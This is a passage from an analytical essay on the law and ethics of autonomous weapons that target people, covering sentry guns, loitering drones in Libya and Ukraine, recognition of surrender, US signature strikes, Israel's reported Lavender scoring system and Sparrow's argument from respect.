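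Mines do badly on the test questions. We can't expect a target's status to hold until the strike, because the mine may outlast the war, after which nobody is a lawful target. A pressure plate can't distinguish lawful targets from protected people and vehicles. Errors kill and maim civilians, many of them children, and an anti-vehicle mine can destroy a full bus. The convention leaves open whether an anti-personnel mine wrongs the enemy soldier it was meant for, since the harm to civilians was reason enough for the ban.

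## Weapons that select soldiers, and soldiers who surrender

The Mine Ban Convention dealt with triggers that either a soldier or a child could set off. Cameras and recognition software can identify people and what they are carrying better than a pressure plate can. Recognizing that a soldier has just stopped fighting is harder, and the legal case against aiming autonomous weapons at regular troops rests mainly on that difficulty.

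### A gun that guards a border

The South Korean company Samsung Techwin built the SGR-A1 to guard the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. It is a fixed gun with three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and pattern-recognition software. In a 2015 essay for Lawfare, Alexander Velez-Green wrote that it can spot a target two miles away by day and one mile at night. It can then call out a warning and recognise movements that signal surrender, such as dropping a weapon and raising both hands. If the intruder does not surrender, the gun can fire a light machine gun from up to 800 metres away.

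Accounts conflict on whether the gun can take that last step without an operator. Human Rights Watch (2012) described it as firing if a human gives the command. Velez-Green cited reliable reports of another mode, in which the gun selects and fires at people by itself, though a nearby operator can switch it off. But in another passage of the same essay, quoted in Stanford CIS's *The South Korean Sentry*, he concluded that the reports conflict too much for anyone to be sure. He also thought that neither the company nor the government could have admitted to such a mode after the bad press about killer robots on the border.

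An official denial would therefore be weak evidence, but Human Rights Watch was campaigning against autonomous weapons and had little reason to understate the gun's independence. The SGR-A1 is an autonomous anti-personnel weapon if its operator has only a veto, but it is not autonomous if the operator must order every burst.

The Human Rights Watch description accompanies a photograph, credited to 2007, of the gun in a test with a surrendering soldier. So people were thinking about surrender early in the gun's history, though a photograph of a staged test doesn't show how often the gun would recognize a surrender correctly.

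### When being there is enough

The SGR-A1 treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy, according to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*. It then tries to identify the person by voice recognition and an access code. The target profile is roughly a person in the zone who has not passed this check.

If no civilian is ever in the zone, the gun doesn't have to make the hardest judgements, such as recognising uniforms or rifles. Fencing a minefield works the same way, by keeping civilians out.

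But under the law of war, no one becomes a target just because of where they are standing. A civilian who climbs a fence is still a civilian, and an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must presume that they are. North Korean defectors have crossed the zone on foot, and a defector might well not know the code.

Maya Brehm warned in her paper for Article 36 that people inside a closed zone would have to show that they are not targets, and the access code requires them to do so. She calls closing a zone a work-around, because users change the environment to suit a weapon that can't handle it as it is. In another of her examples, an army could make its medics "machine-readable" by giving them a tag that enemy sensors detect. The red cross emblem only makes visible a protection that medics already have, so a medic without it is still protected, as is one who wears a military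 uniform and carries a light weapon. Once weapons use tags to identify medics, a medic whose tag has broken may lose that protection in practice.

Brehm's objection is strong against treating a person's presence in the zone as proof that they are a legitimate target, but weaker against the barriers themselves. A fence that keeps farmers out reduces mistakes no matter what triggers the weapon. It becomes a problem when users rely on it instead of checking each person. That would be hard to avoid with the SGR-A1, because if no operator is watching, a person's presence in the zone is most of the evidence available.

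Closing a zone to civilians also does not protect soldiers who are out of the fight, since some of the troops left inside will be wounded or trying to surrender.

### What has happened in Libya and Ukraine

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. In March 2021, a UN panel monitoring sanctions on Libya reported that during fighting there in 2020, remotely piloted aircraft or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said the autonomous weapons had been set up to attack without a data link to their operators. Many news reports took this to be the first time a machine had selected a person to kill.

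The passage supports much less than that. Its "or" leaves unclear which weapons carried out which attacks. The panel described an ability to attack without a link, but it did not describe a particular strike in which a Kargu-2 used that ability or identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had selected and killed by itself. Since the targets included convoys, even an autonomous strike might have been aimed at a truck. The manufacturer, STM, has denied that the drone can attack unless an operator tells it to. The ICRC cites the panel's report only as evidence of a general trend toward offensive weapons such as loitering munitions.

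In Ukraine, radio jamming has given both sides a strong reason to let drones finish an attack by themselves. Usually, a pilot marks a target on a screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it if the link fails over the last few hundred metres. Like a HARM fired at a radar that the crew has identified, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. When the target is a soldier, the pilot has looked at that individual and judged him to be a target. If the soldier throws down his rifle after the link fails, nobody will see it, but the drone is unsupervised for only a few seconds.

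There is less evidence of drones selecting their own targets. Early in the war, Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* described two weapons with some ability to do this. Russia's Lancet circles over an area before attacking, and Ukraine's Punisher works with a smaller reconnaissance drone to hit fuel stores and other fixed sites. Trabucco and Heller could not tell whether either weapon had ever attacked fully autonomously, since a person normally supervises both.

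By 2025, Ukrainian drones carried software that could pick out vehicles and people in a video feed, but it was ordinarily used to help a pilot find or hold a target. When Ukraine used smuggled drones to attack aircraft at Russian bomber bases in June 2025, its security service said that artificial intelligence had taken over when some of the drones lost their signal. Footage of a strike on a soldier rarely shows whether a pilot or the drone selected him, because a drone that a pilot has locked on to him looks the same in its final seconds as one that found him unaided. It is fairly clear that drones complete attacks on people without a pilot's control, but much less clear that they select which people to attack.

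### What counts as surrender

The law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, but no treaty specifies a single way to do it. Nathan Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* cites several recognised methods from the official commentary on Additional Protocol I. Soldiers can lay down their arms and raise their hands, hoist a white flag, or say that they surrender. A ship can lower its flag, and an aircraft can waggle its wings.

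Governments disagree even about what a white flag means. The ICRC lists Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States among those that take it as a wish to negotiate, and Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic among those that take it as surrender. The law has long protected an envoy who comes forward under a white flag to talk, so a machine that did not fire on the person carrying the flag would usually comply with the law on either view. The disagreement matters more for the others in the trench, who have surrendered on the Belgian view but perhaps not on the American one.

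The ICRC also compares a soldier who is laying down his rifle and raising his hands with one who is about to bring a rifle to his shoulder. The two could look alike in sensor data, each showing a person, a rifle and moving arms. A second or two later they look quite different, since one rifle is on the ground and the other is pointing at someone. Much therefore depends on whether the weapon can wait that long before firing.

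Soldiers too badly wounded to defend themselves don't have to signal anything to be protected from attack. The ICRC mentions soldiers who lie unconscious, gesture incoherently because of pain, or move toward the enemy's lines to surrender and get treatment. Each can be mistaken for a soldier who is still able to fight, because healthy soldiers also lie still under fire, and a wounded man staggering toward an enemy position can look like he is attacking it. Wood points out that a soldier with terrible wounds who keeps shooting is still a lawful target.

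Lawyers also dispute whether being defenceless is enough to protect a soldier from attack. The commentary on the Protocol suggests that a defenceless enemy is out of the fight whether or not he has laid down his arms. Wood rejects this, arguing that anyone who is neither captured nor incapacitated can still choose to fight. If the commentary is right, a rifleman caught in an open field under an armed drone might be protected before he makes any gesture of surrender, and a machine would have to judge how helpless he was. Wood would consider him a target until he signals surrender. This view is closer to how air forces have long treated ground troops, and it is easier to program.

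### Sparrow's case against the machines

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives the fullest treatment of the problem in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), which addresses ethics rather than law. He accepts that machines may learn to find enemy troops. One crude method would be to look for any heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. In an Article 36 paper, Brehm denies that such evidence would be enough, even combined with clothing, gestures and location. A medic, for example, can carry a rifle and still be protected from attack. But Sparrow's main point is that a weapon that can find soldiers must also understand what they are doing.

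He gave two reasons why this would stay difficult for perhaps several decades. One was that computers were bad at seeing, especially from a moving platform in poor light. This reason is weaker now, because software that tracks people's limbs in video is common and AI models can describe what is happening in a scene. Smoke, distance and the small computer on a cheap drone still make the task harder in battle.

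The other reason was that surrender depends on intentions. In Sparrow's analysis, a surrendering soldier intends:

- to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands;
- to let the enemy see that he intends this;
- to make it so plain that failing to notice would be negligent or unreasonable.

Soldiers may also fake surrender. Doing so in order to attack is a form of perfidy, which the law forbids. If a machine spares everyone who raises their hands, troops can raise them whenever it flies over and pick up their rifles once it has gone. If the machine is allowed to disregard false signals, it has to distinguish real surrenders from fake ones, which is harder than recognising the signal.

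Drones can't take prisoners. According to Sparrow, soldiers who surrender to a machine and are never collected might be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. The side using the machines might then suspect that every surrender to one is a trick.

Perfidy is a smaller obstacle to lawful use than this suggests. An army could program its weapons to spare anyone who makes a recognised signal of surrender, and accept that some soldiers will fake it. The weapons would be less useful militarily, but they would shoot fewer people who are really surrendering. In practice, commanders who see the same soldiers repeatedly fake surrender might change the settings so that the weapons spare fewer people who signal.

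Sparrow considers several ways around the problem:

| Remedy | How it would help | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each strike | The person looks for signs of surrender | It needs a working link and enough time, and the weapon is no longer autonomous |
| Attack only uncrewed machines | No one's life is at stake | Few armies would want such a limited weapon |
| Attack only people who are firing | Someone who is firing has not surrendered | Enemy troops can lawfully stop firing until the weapon leaves |
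| Use non-lethal weapons | Mistakes kill fewer people | Rubber bullets and gas can still kill |
| Give soldiers surrender beacons | A radio signal is easy to detect | Militias won't have them, and beacons break |
| Use the weapons only where surrender is rare or easy to recognise | Submarines and tank crews have clearer conventions | It rules out most fighting against infantry |

Brehm's objection also applies to the beacons. They would solve the problem fully only if armies agreed that no other signal counted, and then a soldier who raised his hands but whose beacon had a dead battery would be a lawful target. Beacons would do no harm as an additional signal, but the weapon would still have to recognise all the old ones.

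### People who have surrendered to machines

Soldiers surrendered to drones long before Sparrow wrote. In 1991, Iraqi troops on Failaka Island, off Kuwait, signalled their surrender to a Pioneer, a small unarmed aircraft that an American battleship used to direct its guns. They had learned that shelling tended to follow its appearance.

In late 2022, Ukraine's armed forces published instructions telling Russian soldiers how to surrender to a drone. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured pleadingly at a drone above him. Its Ukrainian crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he followed it to Ukrainian lines. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had taken a position in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. According to the brigade, the surviving Russians surrendered when another robot approached, and drones then guided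 them to Ukrainian troops.

People were watching through the cameras in these cases, so the cases are not evidence that an autonomous weapon can recognise surrender. They do weaken the claim that nobody can surrender to a machine because it can't take prisoners, since a drone can lead people to someone who can. They also show how much soldiers improvise. The man near Bakhmut had no white flag, and his gestures made sense because another person could imagine being in that trench. An autonomous weapon would probably recognise surrender more reliably from the published Ukrainian procedure, which in effect creates an agreed signal for one war, than from pleading like his.

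### Are frightened soldiers any better?

Human soldiers also misidentify targets. Trabucco and Heller describe a case in Afghanistan in which American soldiers saw people cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where insurgents had attacked before. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns, and they mistook the women and girls for men because they were carrying grass in their headscarves instead of wearing them. The soldiers killed one person and injured four, all between six and 17 years old.

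Trabucco and Heller blame known weaknesses of human thinking. Heat, noise, fear and lack of sleep all make people worse at identifying what they see. Gunners tend to take an unknown vehicle for an enemy one because they expect to meet the enemy. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. During the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties and 27 of the 35 losses of American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles. A machine doesn't get tired or afraid, and being armed doesn't make it more likely to see guns in other people's hands. But it can acquire biases from its training data.

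The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose arguments they summarise, makes a further point about surrender. A soldier who hesitates may die, but an army can accept losing a robot, so the robot can hold its fire until the person's intent is clear. This is a good answer to the ICRC's example of the two rifles, because the machine can wait to see where the rifle goes. It works only if the army has programmed the weapon to wait, and a gun that is protecting people behind it can't always do so.

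Trabucco and Heller present a lot of evidence on how people fail but little on how machines perform, and they say that nobody has systematically compared the two. They quote the legal scholar Elliot Winter, who divides the task into observation, recognition and judgement, and who thought that machines still lagged behind people in judgement. Their best figure for recognition comes from PatScan, a security system that identifies, with nearly 95 per cent accuracy, the weapon a person is carrying through a doorway or turnstile.

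A battlefield is much less orderly than a doorway, and even 95 per cent accuracy may not be good enough. If 20 people in a town of 1,000 are armed, and a sensor correctly classifies 95 per cent of both the armed and the unarmed, it will flag 19 armed people and 49 unarmed ones. The same sensor would do far better on a front line where nearly everyone is a soldier, so there is reason to doubt any single figure for how well machines distinguish people.

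Machine errors may also spread differently from human ones. A soldier who misreads a gesture makes one mistake, and the soldier beside him may stop him. If thousands of drones share software that misreads the same gesture, they will all make the mistake until someone notices and corrects it. The risk of a massacre could therefore differ even if drones and soldiers had the same average error rate.

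Sparrow sets out three standards for how good a machine has to be. It might have to match what soldiers actually do, match what we can reasonably expect of a soldier who is trying to obey the rules, or be nearly perfect. People who judge rules of war by the suffering they prevent should favour the first, and lowest, standard, since any machine that meets it does no more harm than the soldiers it replaces. But what soldiers actually do includes shooting prisoners out of anger, which is a crime. The middle standard seems best, because the law already applies it to people when it protects anyone whom an attacker "should" recognise as out of the fight.

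### How much the law asks

Wood argues that the law requires attackers to respect a clearly expressed intention to surrender, and that the person surrendering bears the burden of expressing it. On his account, critics who expect attackers to read minds demand more than the law does. The usual gestures also tend to disarm the person making them, since a man with empty hands in the air can't fire a rifle. Trabucco and Heller agree, and hold that recognising surrender doesn't require sensitivity to context, only the ability to spot acts such as throwing up one's hands or raising a white flag.

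This is largely right about raised hands. It is less right about the white flag, because governments disagree about what the flag means, and it leaves out unconscious people, who express nothing. As an example of machines that can already recognise surrender, Wood cites South Korean sentry guns that "are claimed" to do so. One of his two sources is Velez-Green's essay on the SGR-A1. This is evidence that the guns were designed to recognise surrender, but it doesn't show how well they do it.

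Wood again relies on the Rendulic rule when discussing the wounded. Under this rule, attackers are judged on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a wounded man screaming and must spare him if he can no longer fight. The signs of injury a drone must recognise would depend on its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

As with radar-homing weapons, this could reward an army for buying weapons that detect less. Wood partly answers that objection by insisting that a system's limits are no excuse, and that they determine where commanders may use it. In a footnote, he also concedes much of the critics' case, saying that a weapon that guaranteed the death of every enemy soldier would amount to fighting with no survivors. He therefore thinks nearly all autonomous weapons need at least some means of recognising people who are out of the fight,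 or users must limit them, for instance to a single strike that leaves the weapon unable to kill those it has wounded. That would rule out an armed drone that moves along a trench attacking soldiers and cannot recognise those who are out of the fight.

Wood's argument therefore refutes the claim that no autonomous weapon could lawfully strike a person. The ICRC's more cautious claim that realistic uses carry a significant risk of violations could still be true, because that risk depends on how well the weapons perform.

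Few public tests address that point, and one of the more relevant has a medical purpose. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has been running a competition in which drones and ground robots search a simulated disaster scene for casualties and assess their injuries from a distance. Its second round was in 2025. Such sensors might one day help a weapon spare the wounded, but the casualties in the competition want to be found and none holds a rifle. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, expects progress to handle the "contextual nuances of surrender" too, but cites no test of this. He adds that soldiers on foot need not be targets, and that policy could forbid autonomous weapons to engage people.

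### Artillery can't accept surrender either

Armies have long used weapons that can't detect a surrender. An artillery shell can kill a soldier who raises his hands while it is in the air, and nobody considers the gunner a criminal for it. An attacker also doesn't usually have to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before opening fire, so ambushes are lawful.

Sparrow accepts this for weapons on what he calls a tight leash. His example is a torpedo, which may run for up to 40 minutes before it hits. If the ship surrenders in that time, its destruction is a tragedy but not a war crime, because the person who fired had looked at the target and seen no sign of surrender. A weapon on a long leash stays active for a long time and picks from targets that nobody has looked at, so no human has considered whether the people it strikes had surrendered. If attackers owe precautions to each person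 the weapon targets, and not just to soldiers in general, a low overall error rate doesn't fulfil that duty.

Sparrow also raises the ban on denying quarter. Users of a weapon that can't recognise surrender may sincerely wish that it could, so they don't intend to kill everyone. They still break the rule if it requires them to keep surrender possible as well as forbidding that intention, but Sparrow leaves open whether it does. The wider reading fits the rule's purpose better, because an enemy's wish that soldiers could surrender doesn't protect them if they can't.

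Unlike artillery, a weapon that searches for human shapes also finds a soldier more easily when he stands up to surrender, because he matches its target better once he has left cover and is standing still. A shell is aimed at a place, so standing up with his hands raised does not make him more of a target. Observers can also stop a barrage when they see white flags, and the survivors can then surrender to the infantry. The comparison with artillery is therefore fair for a drone that strikes once, within a minute or so, at soldiers whom someone has just observed, but not for one that searches for targets for hours.

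The objection from surrender also depends on what the profile describes. It is very strong against profiles based on shape, uniform or presence in a zone, since all of these stay the same when a soldier gives up. It is much weaker against a profile that matches only people who are firing, because the match ends when they stop. A weapon with this profile would resemble a missile that homes in on a working radar. Sparrow thinks it would still be useful for keeping the enemy's guns silent, but it couldn't attack troops who are moving or lying in wait, which is much of what armies would want it to do.

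On the four test questions, a soldier's membership of an army is stable, but his liability to attack can end within seconds if he is hit or surrenders. Sensors can detect people, rifles and raised hands, and they are improving, but there is little public evidence of how well any weapon recognises surrender or incapacity in battle. An error kills someone the law protects, such as a civilian, a medic or a soldier trying to surrender, and a fault in shared software could repeat it many times. Even a strike without error deliberately targets a person by a pre-set description, so the objection from dignity, if it is sound, applies in full.

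## Strikes on people chosen by criteria drawn up beforehand

If a weapon is bad at picking out people, an obvious remedy is to have a person approve each strike. American drone attacks in Pakistan and Yemen, and Israeli air strikes in Gaza, give some idea of how well that works. In both campaigns, officials set criteria for whom to kill, and people then approved the individual strikes. Neither practice involved an autonomous weapon system as the ICRC defines it, but the criteria served much the same purpose as a target profile.

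### Signature strikes

A "personality strike" is an attack on a particular, known person. In a "signature strike", the attackers don't know who their targets are and rely instead on a signature, a pattern of behaviour or other characteristic that they associate with militants.

Early in 2008, President George W. Bush loosened the rules for American strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas, according to New York Times reporting cited by the blog Geographical Imaginations (2012). Commanders no longer had to confirm a suspected leader's identity. They could attack a convoy that looked like one carrying al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, if they judged the risk to civilians to be low.

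Signature strikes soon outnumbered strikes on known individuals. Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), a summary of Kevin Jon Heller's research, cites a Reuters count of 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010. Only 8 per cent were senior or mid-level figures whom the attackers could have identified beforehand.

ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collects examples of signatures that officials, mostly anonymous, gave to journalists. Some described plainly hostile conduct, such as assembling a car bomb, but others were much vaguer, such as "consorting with known militants". Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, gave the definition as "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". Officials also said that strikes could follow days of surveillance, so identifying a signature may not always have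 been a snap judgement. The rules were reportedly stricter in Yemen, where officials often said that a strike required a plot against Americans.

### Which signatures the law allows

Heller found that lawyers had written almost nothing about whether signature strikes were legal. In *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'* (2013), he concluded that some clearly comply with the rule of distinction, some break it as a matter of law, and others would comply only with evidence that the United States was unlikely to have.

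According to a UCLA International Institute report (2013) on one of his lectures, he asks of each strike whether the signature, if true of someone, would make that person a lawful target, and whether the attackers had enough evidence that it was true of the person targeted. A strike is lawful only if the answer to both questions is yes. The table lists his verdicts alongside the kind of fact each signature describes.

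| Signature | Heller's verdict | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Lawful, though merely being armed is not enough | Conduct |
| Being at a known al-Qaeda compound | Lawful, but if the compound is mainly civilian, only during military use | What a place is for |
| "Facilitating" terrorist activity | Depends on the kind of help | Conduct, loosely defined |
| Being a military-age man in an area of known terrorist activity | Never lawful | Age, sex and location |
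| Consorting with known militants | Never lawful | Contacts |
| Travelling by truck with other armed men in an area al-Qaeda controls | Never lawful | Location and carrying a gun |

"Facilitating" covers guiding an armed group or supplying ammunition during fighting, and Heller thinks doing either would make someone a lawful target. The term could also cover recruiting, raising money, or giving fighters food and lodging, which he thinks would not make someone a lawful target.

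The UCLA report attributes the three outright failures to a lack of evidence, but the signature for military-age men would fail even with better evidence. A drone crew can know that a man is 30 and is standing in a valley where al-Qaeda operates without knowing whether he fights for it. The signatures that pass are closer to what the law depends on, which is what people are doing or what a place is for. Radar-homing weapons do fairly well for the same reason, since a fire-control radar's signal comes from the conduct that makes it a target.

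Even a sound signature needs supporting evidence. According to Heller, to establish that someone belongs to an armed group, an intelligence agency has to follow him over time, intercept his communications and talk to informants. But signature strikes mostly hit low- and middle-level militants in areas where agencies had few intercepts or informants, and agencies were unlikely to put that much effort into such targets. There is also no agreed international standard for how certain an attacker must be.

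The way officials counted the dead made mistakes harder to find. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted every military-age man in a strike zone as a combatant, unless intelligence proved him innocent after his death. If attackers use the same criterion to choose targets and to classify the dead, they can't use their records to find out that the criterion is wrong.

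### How Lavender scored people

Lavender is an Israeli program that came to public attention in April 2024. In *‘Lavender’* (Abraham 2024), an investigation for the magazines +972 and Local Call, six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza described it as a system for marking suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets.

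Human Rights Watch (2024) and two researchers, in Woodcock and Rehak's interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), explain how such a system works:

1. **Collection.** The military gathers surveillance data on Gaza's residents, including phone locations, messages, payments, video and family ties.
2. **Learning.** The program takes a small group of people whom the military has already identified as militants and looks for features they share. Engineers call this positive-unlabelled learning, because the program has examples of militants but no confirmed examples of civilians.
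3. **Scoring.** Everyone in Gaza gets a score from 1 to 100 for how closely he or she resembles the known militants.
4. **Threshold.** Officers choose a score, and anyone above it becomes a potential target.

Nobody outside the military knows exactly which features raise a score. Human Rights Watch points to a 2021 book in which Yossi Sariel, then head of Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar machine. His examples of features include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses, both of which people do when war forces them from their homes.

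During the first weeks of the war, according to Abraham's sources, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers had blanket permission to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male. The officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Other software, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a marked man entered his family's house. They often bombed the house at night with the family inside.

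At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes a little over 200 hours. At an hour each, it would take one officer about 18 years. The army can hardly review a list that long in depth unless it assigns far more people to it. The check that Abraham's source described was also weak. It could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male teacher or taxi driver.

### What the Israeli military denies

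The Israeli military (IDF) told the Guardian that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom its forces may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. Israel has since likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026).

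Part of the IDF's statement is compatible with what the officers said, because the IDF was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. Soldiers under pressure to produce targets may well have skipped a step that the rules required. The denial of any predictive system is harder to accept, because Human Rights Watch found a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at the signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said was first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

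Human Rights Watch could not document when, where or how much the military used these tools. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds that the military seems to have used them more for speed than for accuracy, but warns that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

Further testimony came in September 2026 with the documentary *Naza*, which includes interviews with 24 Israeli intelligence and military insiders, according to Sight and Sound's *NAZA* (2026). That makes it less likely that a handful of officers gave a distorted picture, but Abraham co-directed the film, so it is not a fully independent check on his earlier work. A legal paper by Woodcock and Rehak, published in June 2026, concludes that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. Rehak says they know about the system's data from journalists' investigations,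 so their conclusion depends partly on the accuracy of those accounts.

The newer work also makes it harder to use Lavender as a test of criteria. In a statement about the film, Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, call the killing of civilians calculated and intentional. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the leadership wanted mass destruction and that AI supplied enough approved targets to carry it out. He cites an account in which the prime minister, told after two days that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, asked why it was not 5,000. The army said it had attacked 15,000 by the 35th day. If Ben Daniel is right, stricter criteria might not have lasted long, because commanders under pressure to strike more targets can lower a threshold.

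### Stand-ins for legal categories

Critics of both signature strikes and Lavender object that officials use age, sex, contacts and location as stand-ins for membership of an armed group or direct participation in hostilities, because these details are easier to record. Writing for Article 36, Maya Brehm argues that such categories do not match the legal ones closely enough. She adds that they are gendered and racialised, and that civilian men of military age lose protection as a result, although the law protects them as much as other civilians.

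Criteria based on contacts can mistake journalists for militants, because a reporter who covers militants will share many of their contacts and movements. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, a 2018 US case, one of the two plaintiffs, both journalists, alleged that an American program called SKYNET had identified him as a potential terrorist and that he was on a kill list as a result. The other, whose work on the war in Syria involved interviewing militants, said he had been at the site of four air attacks in a single month. These allegations had not been proven.

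More data can help a program find people who resemble its examples, but it can't correct examples that were wrong. The examples used to train Lavender included civil defence workers, according to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the account. Hamas also governed Gaza, so many people had links to it without fighting for it. A program could correctly identify everyone with such links and still produce a list full of civilians. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023) raises the same concern about autonomous weapons, asking what existing data their makers would use to profile people.

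### Human analysts use stand-ins too

The best reply to the critics is that nobody can see whether a person belongs to an armed group. Human analysts infer it from the person's clothes, companions and movements, and they sometimes do it very badly.

Geographical Imaginations describes a 2010 case in which a Predator drone crew followed three vehicles down a mountain road in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. The crew took adolescents for "military-aged males" and cylindrical objects for rifles, and saw praying as a sign of the Taliban. After three hours, helicopters attacked and killed at least 23 civilians, including women and children.

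That September, the NATO-led force bombed a convoy in Takhar province in what was supposed to be a personality strike on a named Taliban official. It instead killed an election agent, Zabet Amanullah, and nine other campaign workers. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network traced the mistake to over-reliance on phone data. "We were not tracking the names," someone told her, "we were targeting the telephones." The force insisted that it had killed the right man.

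The problem with Lavender is its choice of stand-ins, rather than its use of them. Age and contacts are only weakly tied to anything that makes a person a lawful target, whereas a uniform is a good stand-in because soldiers wear it to show which army they belong to. Software makes this problem worse mainly through scale, because a bad feature in a scoring program affects everyone with a score, while the misreading in Uruzgan was confined to one convoy.

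### Why the mix of targets matters

A classifier's results depend on whom it examines, as with the sensor looking for armed people in a town. A classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time, applied to 100 fighters and 900 civilians, flags 95 fighters and 45 civilians, so about a third of the people flagged are civilians. If the two groups were the same size, one in 20 of the people flagged would be civilians.

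The same classifier gives very different results elsewhere:

| What the classifier examines | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fighters and 900 civilians | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 990 missiles and 10 other objects | About 940 | 0 or 1 | About 0.05% |
| 990 soldiers and 10 civilians | About 940 | 0 or 1 | About 0.05% |
| 10 missiles and 990 other aircraft | 9 or 10 | About 50 | 84% |

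Aiming at missiles doesn't make the classifier any more reliable. Almost every flag is right in the second row because almost everything in that sky is a missile, and a sky full of airliners gives a worse result than the mixed population of fighters and civilians. Soldiers at a front line that civilians have left are, in this one respect, as easy as missiles. (The classifier would also miss about 50 of the 990 missiles, which a ship's crew would mind a great deal more.)

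According to Ynetnews, Lavender's reported 90 per cent accuracy came from checking a random sample of the people it had marked, so the figure already accounts for the mix of militants and civilians in the population. If it held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them were errors. Gaza had a little over two million people, so Lavender would have wrongly marked fewer than one civilian in 500. A classifier that wrongly marked 5 per cent of civilians would have made about 100,000 errors. Either Lavender was remarkably accurate or the people checking the sample used a loose standard for what counted as correct, and the reports of loose training data make the second explanation quite likely. The 90 per cent figure applies only to the threshold in force when the officers took the sample. A lower threshold adds people who resemble known militants less, and more of them will be civilians.

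### What approval added

Human approval did not make up for poor criteria in these cases. A person can correct a bad profile only if they know something it leaves out and have the time and inclination to use that knowledge. The officer with 20 seconds lacked the time and, apparently, the information. The Predator crew had three hours, but they interpreted everything they saw to fit what they already believed. Human Rights Watch adds that people tend to trust a computer's output even when other information contradicts it. Officers may still have prevented some bad strikes, since the strikes they reject rarely become public. But the evidence suggests that human approval alone is not enough, and it gives some support to those who want strict limits on criteria for targeting people, whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

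The four test questions also apply to these strikes. A committed fighter's status may last for months, but a civilian who helps occasionally is a target only while helping, and a name can stay on a list long after the person has stopped fighting or helping. Phone records and drone video show a person's contacts, age and location far more reliably than their function or conduct, and the results get worse as the share of civilians rises. An error kills a civilian, and if the strike is on a home, it may kill the whole family. When there is no error, someone has at least looked at the case before the strike, but if dignity requires real consideration of the person, a 20-second check that he is male is hardly enough.

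## Whether a person is wronged by being killed on a pre-set description

Suppose an enemy soldier is alone in a desert, with no civilians for miles. He is fit to fight and isn't surrendering. An autonomous weapon finds him, correctly identifies him as an enemy soldier and kills him. Suppose instead that he is sitting in a tank and the weapon is searching for tanks. Or suppose he is beside a fire-control radar he has just switched on, and the weapon is searching for its signal.

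On the usual reading of the law of war, all three killings are lawful, and nobody has mistaken an airliner for a missile or an ambulance for a troop carrier. Real battles are rarely this clear, but setting those problems aside means that any remaining objection must be to the killing itself. Someone who wants to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons on moral grounds, while allowing weapons aimed at objects, needs an objection that applies to killing the man on foot but not the man in the tank.

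### Respect for an enemy

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, considers cases much like these. He grants that machines might identify military targets very reliably in restricted settings, such as attacks on tanks, ships or aircraft in a defined area, and perhaps do it better than people. He then asks what could still be wrong with letting them. His argument builds on an article by the philosopher Thomas Nagel:

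1. Even in war, people owe each other respect as human beings. In Nagel's words, whatever someone does to another person intentionally must be "aimed at him as a subject".
2. Killing can meet this standard. A soldier who asks whether a man is a combatant, and holds fire if he isn't, acknowledges that the man might have a right not to be attacked.
3. This requires a relationship between two people, the one who kills and the one who dies.
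4. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, nobody decides whether that particular person should live or die, so the relationship is missing.
5. The killing is therefore disrespectful, however accurate the weapon is.

If this is sound, it applies to all three killings, since nobody decides whether the man in the tank should die either. Sparrow seems to accept that, because he thinks something is wrong even in the restricted settings he has in mind, which mostly involve vehicles, ships and aircraft.

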